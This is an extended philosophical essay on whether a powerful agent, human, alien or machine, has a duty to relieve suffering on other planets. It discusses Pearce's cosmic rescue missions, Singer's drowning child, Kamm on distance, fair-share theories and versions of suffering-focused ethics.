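# Whether a powerful agent has a duty to relieve suffering beyond its own civilisation

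## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the duty to help others stops at neighbours and compatriots or extends to distant strangers and animals. The same question arises about beings on other planets. An agent able to act across interstellar distances, whether a future humanity, an alien civilisation or a machine, might have a duty to relieve their suffering, even if they have never heard of it and their only claim to its help is that they suffer.

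The British philosopher David Pearce defends such a duty. His manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) called for the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. A reader, Tom Murcko, began an objection by arguing that if the project is right and applies to all sentient beings, not only those on Earth, then humanity has an obligation to spread through the universe as quickly as is practical and eliminate suffering everywhere. Replying in HedWeb's *Objections*, Pearce accepted the obligation wherever it is technically feasible to meet it, and called the project an application of technology to "a very homely moral precept writ large".

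### The four premises

The argument does not depend on the details of Pearce's programme. In a general form it runs:

1. Suffering is bad, whoever undergoes it.
2. An agent that can prevent something very bad at a tolerable cost ought to do so.
3. The cosmos contains, or may well contain, much suffering outside the agent's own civilisation.
4. The agent can relieve that suffering without causing something comparably bad.

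Therefore, the agent ought to relieve it.

Premise 1 covers every sentient being, meaning any being whose experiences can feel good or bad to it. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, use "suffering" mainly for something a being experiences, such as an excruciating mental state, but note that other writers use it for whatever makes a life go badly, felt or not. The experiential sense suits the argument better because it applies to creatures that have no plans to frustrate. Knutsson and Vinding care chiefly about severe suffering, and they add that some victims have not accepted their suffering, either because they reject it outright or because, like most animals, they cannot form a judgement about it.

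Premise 2 states a duty of beneficence (a duty to help others, as distinct from a duty not to harm them). The argument needs this premise because someone could accept everything so far and still think that suffering on another planet is not our responsibility. The premise is close to the principle that Peter Singer illustrated with a child drowning in a pond. How demanding the duty is depends on how much sacrifice one considers tolerable.

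Humanity has no direct evidence for premise 3. Pearce concedes on HedWeb that present instruments could not detect any suffering creatures on other planets, so he argues from biology. Life seems to have begun early in Earth's history, which may mean that it begins easily. Animals that move about need to register what harms and helps them, and a nervous system with pain and pleasure does this efficiently, so it could well evolve more than once. However, nobody can yet explain how life started, complex cells may have needed a long run of unlikely events, and astronomers have found no sign of life anywhere else. The slides for Pearce's talk *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (2025) still list "Rare Earthism", the view that Earth's biosphere is a near-unique accident, as a live possibility. If it is true, he thinks, humanity would fulfil its responsibilities by ending suffering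 on Earth.

The words "may well contain" allow for this uncertainty. An agent can have a reason to look for victims without being sure that there are any. The agent also need not be human. For a powerful civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy, premise 3 is simply true, since Earth is one of the places it would find.

People who agree about everything else tend to disagree about premise 4. Moral theories differ on what counts as "comparably bad". Some count only further suffering, while others include killing or overriding the wishes of those being helped. People also dispute the facts. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and shares Pearce's concern, estimates in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that space colonisation by humans or their descendants has about a 70% chance of causing more suffering than it reduces.

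Many who accept the argument also believe that the duty becomes more urgent as the amount of suffering grows. This assumes that suffering adds up across individuals, as most people seem to believe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) observes that people lose interest in adding happy lives to a population that is already large and happy, but would regard each additional suffering being as just as bad as the one before. Even some who put suffering first reject the assumption, however. Knutsson and Vinding report that Richard Ryder and Joseph Mendola both refuse to sum suffering across individuals and give absolute priority to whoever is worst off. For Ryder, a million planets of suffering animals would be no worse than one, provided that the worst-off creature suffered equally in both cases. He could accept the duty of rescue, but on his view the size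 of the cosmos would not make it more urgent.

### What makes an agent powerful enough

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Humanity cannot currently help anyone on another planet, so it has no duty to. In this argument, an agent is sufficiently powerful when it has three things.

The agent needs to know where the suffering is and how to relieve it. This includes knowing how to tell sentient creatures from insentient ones, which Pearce lists as an unsolved problem.

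The argument also requires that the agent be able to reach those who are suffering. The galaxy is some 100,000 light years across and has perhaps 400 billion stars, and Pearce estimates that a project on that scale would take millions or tens of millions of years. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, there is also a limit to how far an agent can ever reach. Perhaps only the local supercluster of galaxies will ever be accessible from Earth. The region within the limit is called the affectable universe, and no one here has a duty to relieve suffering outside it.

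Finally, premise 2 applies only if the intervention takes a tolerable amount of the agent's resources. Pearce proposes using von Neumann probes, robotic spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local materials. The agent would supply the first few probes, and the resources it needed would hardly increase with the number of planets they visited.

An agent that gains the power to relieve suffering loses the excuse that it cannot help, though the suffering is no worse than before. Pearce holds that utilitarians anywhere must maximise the well-being of all "accessible sentience" if doing so is technically feasible and no countervailing argument applies. An agent's obligations would therefore grow with its abilities, and Pearce asks in his 2025 slides what their theoretical upper bounds might be. "Ought implies can" does not settle whether an agent that is still too weak has a duty to become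 stronger. Murcko's phrase "as quickly as is practical" implies that it does have this duty, which demands more than anything in the four premises.

### Who accepts that suffering is bad

Several ethical traditions support Premise 1. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise the total of happiness minus suffering, accept it as half of their theory. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, valued a reduction in suffering as much as an equal increase in happiness, so for him intense suffering across a planet would be a great loss of value wherever the planet was. Kant's ethics includes a duty to promote the happiness of others. The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva argued that we should "dispel the pains of all". Pearce thinks that even people who object only to "unnecessary" suffering may be committed to cosmic rescue without realising it, though he admits that much depends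 on what "necessary" means.

Suffering can also be given priority for practical reasons. Animal Ethics' *Suffering-focused ethics* distinguishes the claim that suffering matters more than happiness from the claim that reducing suffering does more good, given how much of it there is and how easily it comes about. A classical utilitarian can accept only the second claim and still send the probes.

The argument requires impartiality, and one can be impartial with or without a special concern for suffering. It therefore does not depend on the family of views known as suffering-focused ethics, and such a view is not enough to establish it. Knutsson and Vinding point out that some of these views would direct people mostly to suffering near them, among family and community. A suffering-focused view does affect how strong the duty is and what would count as fulfilling it.

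### The forms of suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give reducing suffering some degree of priority over promoting other goods. Most people who hold these views think other things matter too.

**Negative utilitarianism** is the simplest and most extreme form. It holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and it gives happiness no weight of its own. The view is usually traced to a remark by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes him as seeing "no symmetry between suffering and happiness", because suffering makes "a direct moral appeal for help" and there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. That page also credits Popper with the name, but most scholars credit R. N. Smart, who criticised the view in 1958.

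Popper's views are an awkward basis for a duty to relieve suffering beyond one's own civilisation. He was writing about human misery and public policy, and he wanted governments to fight avoidable suffering because he distrusted grand plans for happiness. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* notes the irony that only utopian planning could carry out the negative utilitarian programme in full.

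The argument is strongest for a negative utilitarian. Under premise 2, the rescuer's lost pleasures and unbuilt monuments don't count as costs, and under premise 4, only more suffering is "comparably bad". Thomas Hurka objects to negative utilitarianism with an example that Knutsson and Vinding discuss, a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarians must create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories have worse implications in similar cases, and that nobody ever faces such a choice. Hurka's objection to negative utilitarianism is serious, but it weakens the argument for rescue less, because that argument concerns beings who already exist.

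**Weighted views**, also known as weak negative utilitarianism, give suffering more weight than happiness, for instance three times as much. They imply a stronger duty of rescue than classical utilitarianism does, but enough happiness can still outweigh that duty.

**Threshold views** lie in between. As EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* defines them, they hold that there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh, though happiness can outweigh lesser suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, tests this intuition by asking whether one would rather die painlessly now or undergo the worst possible torture for a week and then enjoy forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Many people would refuse the torture. The Center grants that some would accept it, but adds that accepting such a bargain for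 oneself does not justify imposing it on someone else. For a rescuer, this implies that the severity of suffering matters more than the number of planets affected. Relieving torture-level agony would take priority over any amount of happiness, while relieving moderate hardship would have to compete with other projects.

The standard difficulty for a threshold view is where to put the threshold. As *against negative utilitarianism* argues, being scalded in boiling water can become gradually less unpleasant as the water cools, until it is a slight inconvenience. A threshold theorist has to say that somewhere along the way the suffering changes from impossible to outweigh to possible to outweigh. Simon Knutsson has replied that each addition of happiness might be worth less than the last. If the total value of happiness has a ceiling, enough suffering will outweigh it without any sudden jump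 in the scale of pain. This seems a fair answer, but it implies that a galaxy of happy people may be worth hardly more than a planet of them.

The fourth form is a **non-consequentialist duty to relieve suffering**. Jamie Mayerfeld defends a weighty duty of this kind, which other moral considerations may override, alongside rights that protect life and autonomy. On such a view, even if all four premises are true, the rescuer still has to be careful about method, because killing the victims or taking over their lives would count as "comparably bad" in itself, regardless of its effect on total suffering. Ragnar Ohlsson (1979) goes further and proposes a binding norm that benefits to people whose lives would be acceptable anyway cannot outweigh the wrong of failing to save someone from death or unbearable suffering. As Knutsson and Vinding quote it, the norm covers only "another human being",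 so it would need rewording to cover the inhabitants of another planet.

### One choice and three rankings

An example adapted from the Center on Long-Term Risk shows where these theories agree. A ship has time to fly to only one of two planets. One planet has 1,000 miserable beings, whom the crew could help to live happily. The other is empty, and the crew could settle it with 20,000 new, happy beings. The example assumes that a miserable life has a welfare of −10 and a happy one +1.

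| | Rescue the 1,000 | Create the 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total suffering | 0 | 10,000 |
| Classical score | +1,000 | **+10,000** |
| Weighted score (suffering × 3) | **+1,000** | −10,000 |
| Negative score (suffering only) | **0** | −10,000 |

The classical utilitarian flies to the empty planet, while the weighted and negative utilitarians go to the rescue. The Center's original case has a million new beings, which gives creating them a classical score of +990,000 and a weighted score of +970,000, so the weighted utilitarian also chooses the empty planet. It would take a weight of about 100 on suffering to prevent this. The negative utilitarian goes to the rescue however many new beings there are. Where enormous populations are possible, a moderate extra weight on suffering may therefore protect the victims less than it appears to.

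If the empty planet is not an option, and the crew can only help or stay at home, all three views agree that rescue is better. Staying at home scores −10,000 on the classical utilitarian view, −30,000 on the weighted view and −10,000 on the negative view.

The theories also disagree about what counts as a rescue. If the crew killed the 1,000 painlessly, there would be no suffering and no happiness. A classical or weighted utilitarian would rank this below helping them to live happily, but a negative utilitarian who looked only at these numbers would rank the two equally. This is the basis of the objection that negative utilitarianism favours ending all life. Classical utilitarianism has the opposite problem, because it sets no point at which to stop adding pleasure. Pearce's slides associate it with a "utilitronium shockwave", the conversion of all accessible matter into whatever produces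 the most pleasure, which the original inhabitants might not survive either.

The cases that follow bear on different premises. The drowning child concerns the duty to help and whether distance or the sacrifice required limits it (premise 2). The mission to a planet of suffering animals depends on such planets existing (premise 3), and wild animals on Earth test whether anyone can intervene without doing comparable harm (premise 4). The Prime Directive, where the possible harm is interference itself, and the debate over whether an expanding civilisation would add to suffering also concern premise 4. *Three Worlds Collide* has beings who refuse rescue, so it raises doubts about premise 1 as well as premise 4. Seeding a lifeless planet and sterilising a living one test how much premise 1 permits to prevent suffering. Older and stronger civilisations may exist, which makes it unclear which agent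 premise 2 obliges to act. Premise 4 does not hold for victims beyond anyone's reach, because it requires that someone can help them.

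## The drowning child and how far a duty to help reaches

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million. Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries who could have given more and did not were acting wrongly. His best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death.

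Singer states two principles, either of which would explain why the passer-by ought to do this:

- **The strong principle.** If we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do so.
- **The moderate principle.** If we can prevent something very bad "without thereby sacrificing anything morally significant", we ought to do so.

Singer's two principles differ over which sacrifices excuse someone from helping. Under the moderate principle, any morally significant loss is an excuse, even one much smaller than the harm the victim faces. Under the strong principle, the loss has to be about as important as the harm. Singer believes the strong principle is correct. He offers the moderate one to show that even people who reject the strong principle would have to change how they live.

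The "tolerable cost" in premise 2 of the argument for cosmic rescue could fit either principle. The strong principle also covers premise 4, because Singer counts causing something else just as bad, or doing something wrong in itself, as a comparable sacrifice.

### Moving the child

Singer first argues that distance does not weaken the duty to help. He sees no moral difference between helping a neighbour's child a few yards away and helping a stranger in Bengal, since impartiality rules out giving people's needs less weight because of where they are. Distance may still matter in practice, as someone nearby may be better able to judge what a victim needs and to provide it. Singer thought that by 1971 fast communication and relief workers on the spot had largely removed this advantage.

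The two principles require the same thing at the pond. They require different amounts of giving when the victims are abroad, because there are millions of them and another gift can always help another person. The strong principle requires people to keep giving until a further gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. The moderate principle would allow them to stop much sooner, but they would have to give up spending that has no moral significance, such as buying new clothes to look well dressed. Singer expected even this to slow the consumer society and perhaps to end it.

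Singer also discusses animals and beings from other planets in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017). He asks his students whether scientists would have been justified in killing E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, to dissect him. They all say no, so they accept that a being can have a moral claim on us without being human. Singer argues that such a claim doesn't depend on intelligence, because human infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail a test of intelligence, and their interests surely count. In his view, suffering of the same intensity and duration is equally bad whatever the sufferer's species or home planet.

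It may be hard to tell whether an alien organism can suffer. We infer from animals' nervous systems and behaviour that they feel pain, and our common ancestry with them makes the inference safer. Aliens would probably share no ancestor with us. The octopus is the closest comparison we have, since its line separated from ours about 600 million years ago, yet its behaviour gives strong evidence of a mind. In the Nautilus essay, Singer recommends giving equal consideration to beings that might be sentient, with a discount for the uncertainty. If each organism had a 10% chance of being sentient, relieving ten would count as much as relieving one being that certainly suffered. If a planet had billions of them, a discount of that size would make little difference to the case for helping.

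The students agree that scientists may not harm E.T., but that alone does not establish a duty to spend resources on helping him. Singer believes that we have a duty to make such a being's life go well, though only where this is "a reasonable use of our resources", which sounds closer to his moderate principle than to his strong one.

If the child is on another planet, the practical reasons to start with nearby victims become strong again. News from a star 50 light years away takes 50 years to arrive, and the victim may be dead by then. Singer's reasoning therefore allows an agent to favour victims at home until it can place a probe or something similar there to do what relief workers did in Bengal. From then on, the strong principle would require the agent to keep sending help until its own losses were comparable to the suffering it relieved. The moderate principle would require only the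 help it could send without significant loss, which might be enough if probes copy themselves. Pearce uses a drowning toddler to argue for such a mission.

### Whether nearness matters in itself

Most people think it depraved to ignore a starving person on their doorstep but permissible to ignore one abroad. The American philosopher Frances Kamm argues that nearness can matter in itself. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of notes on moral psychology, quotes two cases she uses to support this. In each, a traveller in a foreign country is the only person who knows that many children are drowning, and she can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The children are in a pond beside her in the first case and in a distant part of the country in the second. The cost and the chance of success are the same, but Kamm thinks the traveller has a stronger duty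 in the first case.

Kamm tentatively explains why distance could matter morally. Morality permits people to give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would, and someone who uses this permission may also acquire a duty to take care of what is associated with her, such as the area near the resources she could use to help. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) therefore denies that only the distance between the helper and the stranger could matter, since an agent can also be near other things.

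Applied to space, this explanation would give a civilisation with probes around a thousand planets a thousand neighbourhoods to look after. Oddly, a civilisation could then limit its duties to its own neighbourhood by never sending a probe, even if it could easily send one.

Experimental evidence also counts against the intuition that distance matters. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann (2013) tested Kamm's cases and found that people felt slightly more obliged in the near case, but this was because the traveller learned of the suffering more directly. When the researchers held directness constant, distance made no difference. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* concludes that this undermines Kamm's argument, and also any argument that our moral intuitions are unreliable because they respond to distance. Singer's appeal to impartiality is unaffected, since it does not depend on why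 people judge as they do.

If directness is what moves people, a civilisation might feel little obligation towards a planet it knew only from a statistical estimate, and much more once recordings of the victims arrived. The suffering would have been just as bad before the recordings came. *Fellow Strangers* (Hartford, 2021) considers several other things that distance may stand in for, including the lack of any relationship, doubt about whether help will work, a sense that the problem is too big, and the presence of other possible helpers. All of these could apply to a distant planet. Doubt about whether help will work is a good reason to hold back, but it disappears as the agent becomes more capable.

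Hartford also separates whether an act is wrong from how much blame the agent deserves. Ignoring a stranger who is drowning in front of you shows a worse attitude to other people than ignoring one you have only read about, even if both omissions are equally wrong. This distinction seems to capture much of what people find plausible in Kamm's view. It would make a civilisation less blameworthy for neglecting distant planets, but it would not make the neglect permissible.

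### Community, contract and property

Partialists hold that we have special obligations to our families, friends and fellow citizens. Hartford points out that neither extreme is attractive. If we had obligations only to our own, we could let a stranger drown, and if we had to be completely impartial, we would have to save two drowning strangers instead of our own child. A moderate partialist therefore accepts some duty to strangers but puts it second. This gives a civilisation good reason to deal with severe suffering at home before it launches probes. Once it has done so, special obligations could excuse it from helping elsewhere only if making comfortable citizens more comfortable took priority over relieving others' agony.

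Cosmopolitans, who hold that everyone has an equal moral claim whatever their nationality, would reject even that priority. Singer discusses the philosopher J. O. Urmson's suggestion that societies treat as duties mainly the rules they need to survive. A society has to prevent killing and theft, but it can survive without helping outsiders. Singer grants that this may explain why people regard foreign aid as charity, but he says it does not justify that view, because the moral point of view extends beyond the interests of one's own society.

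Reciprocity is a more radical way to limit the duty. Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes ground morality in agreements that benefit everyone who makes them. David Gauthier, who defended such a theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted that animals fall outside it. Suffering creatures on another planet, who could neither help nor threaten their rescuer, would fall outside it too. So would some humans with profound disabilities, and most people find that exclusion unacceptable. The theory also makes moral standing depend on relative power. A civilisation far more powerful than humanity would have nothing to gain from an agreement with us, so on this view it would do no wrong by leaving us to suffer.

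Other contract theories are less harsh. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. If the choosers did not know their planet or species either, they would have strong reason to want a duty of rescue. But Rawls devised the test for the institutions of a single society, and anyone who extends it this far has already assumed that all sentient beings count.

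Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that nobody may force people to help others at their own expense. This is compatible with Singer's argument, because by "obligation" Singer means only that a person ought to do something, and he leaves open whether anyone may make them do it. He also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in "superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor. A libertarian would reject that, but could still think badly of someone who let the child drown. For cosmic rescue, the libertarian view mainly affects who pays. A government would have no right to tax its citizens to build probes, but if the probes copied themselves, a few willing donors might be enough.

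### How much the duty can demand

Many people who accept a duty to strangers think that Singer's strong principle is too demanding. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, distinguishes three complaints. The first is the size of the sacrifice. The second, due to Bernard Williams and Peter Railton, is that people would have to abandon the commitments that make their lives their own. The third, due to Michael Slote, is that people would lose their freedom of choice. Someone deciding between philosophy and law, for example, would have to become a lawyer, because lawyers can give more away. A civilisation could raise similar complaints. Under the strong principle, it could pursue art or exploration only to the extent that doing so helped it rescue others or mattered as much as the suffering it could otherwise relieve.

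In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposes a prerogative to give one's own interests extra weight. If the weight is 100, a person may refuse to bear a loss unless doing so would spare others a loss more than 100 times as large. People then don't have to give until they are as badly off as those they help. The passer-by at the pond must still rescue the child, because the passer-by's loss is tiny compared with the child's.

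Singer rejects a similar claim by John Arthur, that we may favour our own purposes because they are ours. He thinks moral judgement requires impartiality. He allows that things usually go better when each person is mainly responsible for their own life, but regards this as a useful rule that gives way when people are starving. Arthur did persuade him that the moderate principle is too weak, because people can disagree about what is morally significant, and someone who sincerely thought fashionable clothes significant could escape it.

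Another objection is that a duty should not become heavier because other people neglect it. Singer considers the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 to the refugees, because £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough. He replies that this follows only if everyone else does give £5, and they will not. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, develops the objection into a general theory. He argues that the real fault in utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply, and he treats beneficence as a collective responsibility. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that the demands on someone who complies "should not exceed what they would be under full compliance". As DiGiovanni explains the rule, the agent works out how well off it would be if everyone did as much good as they could, then does as much good as possible in the actual world without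 becoming worse off than that.

Murphy's rule can be tested by imagining two children drowning in the pond and two adults beside it, one of whom walks away. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reports that Murphy does not think the other adult is required to save the second child, since the fair share was one child each. DiGiovanni notes that the rule can require the second rescue if it involves no extra sacrifice, so in his version saving the first child ruins the rescuer's shoes and saving the second would ruin an expensive watch. Under Murphy's rule, the rescuer may then let the second child drown to protect the watch. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that victims, like rescuers, should not have to suffer for other people's failings, and that victims have far more to lose.

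Horton's own proposal seems better than either extreme. He agrees that it is unfair to make people do more than their share, but thinks the unfairness matters more when the extra sacrifice is greater. It matters little if they would lose only a watch, and may be decisive if they would be ruined. An agent that could rescue a whole planet at small sacrifice to itself would have little ground for complaint, even if a dozen equally capable neighbours refused to help.

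Murphy's rule does not reduce the demands on an agent that is the only one able to help. Full compliance then means that this agent does everything it can, so its fair share is the whole task. Murphy recognises a related problem in his dissertation, *Fair Morality*. An agent with unusual abilities may have to sacrifice more than others even when everyone complies, which Murphy counts as a source of unfairness. Even so, few philosophers would deny that a strong swimmer has a greater duty than a weak one to go into deep water.

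### A thousand victims and a trillion

A more powerful agent can rescue each victim with less sacrifice, but it can also reach more victims. The total sacrifice needed to rescue them all therefore grows whenever the number of victims rises faster than the sacrifice per rescue falls.

Suppose a civilisation has a fixed budget of 100 units. It spends 20 on luxuries of no moral significance, 50 on projects such as science and art, and 30 on necessities. The projects are morally significant, but a unit of them matters less than relieving 100 victims. Each unit of necessities it gave up would make 1,000 of its own members suffer as badly as the victims. At first it can reach 1,000 victims, and one unit rescues 100 of them. Later it can reach a trillion, and one unit rescues 100 million. The table uses these invented figures to show how much the civilisation must give.

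| | 1,000 victims | A trillion victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rescuing everyone | 10 units | 10,000 units |
| Strong principle | 10 units, rescuing all | 100 units, rescuing 10 billion |
| Moderate principle | 10 units, rescuing all | 20 units, rescuing 2 billion |
| Murphy's rule, with 10 equal agents | 1 unit, rescuing 100 | 100 units, rescuing 10 billion |
| Murphy's rule, with 1,000 equal agents | 0.01 units, rescuing 1 | 10 units, rescuing 1 billion |

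With 1,000 victims, Singer's two principles require the same thing, because the agent can rescue everyone by giving up only luxuries. With a trillion victims, each rescue takes a millionth of the resources, but rescuing everyone takes a thousand times as much in total. The moderate principle requires no further help once the agent's luxuries run out, however many victims remain.

The strong principle requires the civilisation to give up its projects and then its necessities. At the earlier rate, giving up a unit of necessities would have made 1,000 members suffer to relieve 100 victims, so the principle would not have required it. At the later rate, the same unit relieves 100 million victims. Scheffler's prerogative would let the civilisation keep its necessities only if it could count its own interests more than 100,000 times as heavily as those of others. The strong principle itself would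 not require giving them up if depriving members of necessities were wrong in itself.

Under Murphy's rule, how much a civilisation must give depends on how many others could help. If there are ten equal agents and a trillion victims, it must give everything it has, because all ten together could rescue only a tenth of the victims. If there are 1,000 agents, each one's share falls to 10 units, a tenth of its resources. The civilisation owes no more than that even if the other 999 do nothing.

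A civilisation that spent its whole budget at once would have nothing left to help anyone later. Singer makes a similar point about foreign aid: a country that gave away 40% of its national income might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25% of a larger income. The strong principle could therefore require a young civilisation to spend little on rescue and much more on growth, and the victims who died in the meantime would get nothing. Even if it spent all 100 units, the civilisation in the table would reach only 1% of the trillion, so it also has to choose whom to save first.

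The case of the child in the pond is also simple because the child wants to be saved, whereas a civilisation on another planet might prefer to run its own affairs.

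## The rescue mission to a planet of suffering animals

Suppose a planet has animals but no civilisation. Its animals die of hunger, thirst and cold, predators eat many of them alive, and no species there could ever invent medicine or farming. Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* proposed to end suffering of this kind on Earth. According to Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Pearce also coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve it elsewhere. Because a rescuer would have no government, culture or settled way of life to override, this case raises fewer moral complications than most, and the main doubts about it are factual.

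### What the probes would do

In his reply to Murcko on HedWeb, Pearce proposes using self-copying von Neumann probes for the rescue mission. If each probe builds two copies and sends them to other stars, there will be enough probes for every star in the galaxy in fewer than 40 generations. Pearce calls the technology feasible and well researched, though he notes that its designers have not usually had a "mercy mission" in mind.

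In his 2025 slides, Pearce dismisses human space travel as unrealistic and leaves the mission to artificial intelligence. He believes that digital computers have no experiences, because they cannot bind their separate operations into one conscious mind. On this view the probes would not suffer on the way, but if he is wrong, the mission might add billions of machines to the victims. His view also makes suffering harder to detect, because a machine that has never felt pain cannot recognise it by comparison with its own case. It would need to look for some physical sign of suffering, and nobody has found one.

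The treatment comes from Pearce's plans for Earth. Genetic engineers would turn predators into plant-eaters. Prey would then multiply until they starved, so the engineers would also limit births with contraceptive vaccines or gene drives (genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half). They would also alter genes that affect sensitivity to pain, such as SCN9A. Animals would still need to notice injuries and dangers, so Pearce wants them to live on "gradients of bliss", where a burn would feel less pleasant than ordinary life but never bad. Software would monitor each habitat and correct mistakes. Pearce also considers "retiring" a planet's life, which means phasing it out, but rules this out as politically unacceptable rather than on moral grounds.

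Pearce expects the same blueprint to work on other planets. He argues that few kinds of habitat can support animals and that similar habitats tend to produce similar solutions, a pattern biologists call convergent evolution. This conclusion seems hasty. Birds and insects both fly, but their wings evolved separately and have little in common. Alien animals could likewise feel pain without SCN9A, or even DNA. The probes could pursue Pearce's aims, but they would have to study each planet before developing the tools.

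### Whether the animals exist and can suffer

Tomasik calls rescue missions "a nice idea" but has three doubts about them. Nobody has found extraterrestrials, any that exist might not suffer as animals on Earth do, and humanity might not support the effort.

Pearce can answer that the failure to find alien animals proves little, because no present instrument could detect them. The failure to find signals or vast engineering works is better evidence, but only against advanced civilisations. Animals lived on Earth for more than 500 million years before humans built a radio, and a distant astronomer listening for signals then would have heard nothing. The galaxy could contain many planets that have animals but send no signals.

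Tomasik expects most alien life to resemble bacteria or plants. Pearce accepts that this is possible. His case for expecting something worse runs as follows:

1. Life begins with carbon and liquid water. A carbon atom can bond with as many as four others, which allows it to form long and complex molecules, and Pearce thinks that no other element could do the same job.
2. On some planets, this life becomes multicellular and begins to move about.
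3. Natural selection gives these animals a nervous system that signals benefit and harm, as pleasure and pain do on Earth.
4. The animals really feel these states.

The second step is the least certain. On Earth, about three billion years passed between the first life and the first animals, which may mean that animals rarely evolve.

The last step also needs an argument, because a signal of damage can be useful without hurting. Pearce notes that engineers can program a robot to behave as if it were in pain when it feels nothing. He thinks alien animals would differ from the robot because they would have organic nervous systems, as we do, so their chemistry matters to his argument. Many philosophers deny that feeling depends on what a brain is made of. Even if they are right, the conclusion still holds if anything that plays the role of pain is painful, because the animals' signals would play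 that role. It fails only if feeling requires some further feature that alien brains might lack.

Tomasik partly agrees with Pearce. He considers it "moderately likely" that intelligent species tend to become conscious, since consciousness seems useful for planning and for forming a picture of oneself. This is a weaker reason to expect feeling in simple animals, which plan little. The octopus is only partial evidence that feeling can evolve more than once, because it and humans inherited some of the same cell types from a common ancestor.

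*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper about seeding other planets, argues that natural selection favours suffering directly. Pain steers animals away from injury and illness, and the paper cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward. It also acknowledges that Earth is the only known example. Even if pain is useful everywhere, animals might not feel it most of the time, because constant pain would carry no information. The total amount of suffering probably depends more on how animals reproduce. Where they have far more young than their habitat can feed, most of the young will die early, and this could happen on any planet where life evolved by natural selection.

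Overall, a galaxy without other animals seems a more serious possibility than a galaxy full of animals that feel nothing.

### Whether a rescuer may stay at home

Tomasik doubts that the public would support a rescue mission, because environmentalists would ask humanity to leave alien habitats alone and other people would not want to spend the energy unless they could also mine the planets. In his slides, Pearce predicts "immense opposition" even to his plans for Earth. He replies that humans already interfere with nature on a huge scale, so they can only choose whether to do it callously or benevolently. That reply does not work for an alien planet that nobody has touched, because humans could still choose not to interfere, so Pearce needs a separate argument against leaving it alone.

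Tomasik is predicting what people will do, and they may have a duty that they will not fulfil. The prediction matters more to someone deciding whether to promote space travel in the hope of a rescue. Tomasik advises against relying on that hope because he thinks expansion into space would probably add to suffering. Pearce concedes that the mission would need more political cohesion, over a longer time, than any human society could manage today. Self-copying probes reduce this difficulty because the people at home would not have to keep supporting the mission after launch, but they would have to trust that the probes' instructions survived millions of years of copying.

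On HedWeb, Pearce argues that doing nothing can be as culpable as doing harm. He compares the risks of inaction and intervention to those run by absentee landlords and hands-on managers. The comparison is imperfect, since a landlord is responsible for a building because he owns it, and nobody owns an alien planet. Pearce's example of a drowning toddler is better. A passer-by can't rule out that the child will become the grandfather of a future Hitler, but everyone agrees that the passer-by should save the child anyway.

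The drowning toddler example works because the passer-by has no more reason to expect distant harms from the rescue than distant benefits. The child is as likely to be the ancestor of a great benefactor as of a tyrant, so these possibilities cancel out and leave the certain fact that a child is drowning. A rescuer who removes the predators from an ecosystem, however, can foresee that their prey may overrun the food supply, and there are many more ways to disrupt a food web than to improve it. The toddler case therefore shows that unknown consequences do not excuse inaction, but it does not cover harms that a rescuer has particular reason to expect.

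Pearce also compares intervention to the use of anaesthetics, which he says doctors would have been reckless to avoid merely because they carried unknown risks. He adds that scientists should research such risks with all possible rigour. He claims only a "presumptive case" for eradicating extraordinary suffering wherever it occurs. Anyone who would leave the animals to suffer has to give a reason, and a good enough reason would defeat the presumption. Pearce argues that a sceptic who believes no moral claim is true cannot give such a reason, because the sceptic cannot consistently say that we *ought* to leave the animals alone.

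### What waiting costs

An agent that accepts the duty still has to decide when to begin. Pearce thinks a demand to wait until we fully understand what we are doing "cuts little ice in an emergency". The amount of suffering does not in itself determine when to act, though many people feel that so much of it must call for haste.

Suppose that *N* planets each contain an amount *s* of suffering a year, and that animals will live on each for another *L* years after probes could first arrive. If a mission launched now has a probability *p* of ending the suffering, it relieves *pNsL* on average. If the agent spends *D* years improving the treatment, and this raises the probability to *q*, the mission relieves *qNs*(*L* − *D*). Waiting is better when

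*q*/*p* > *L*/(*L* − *D*).

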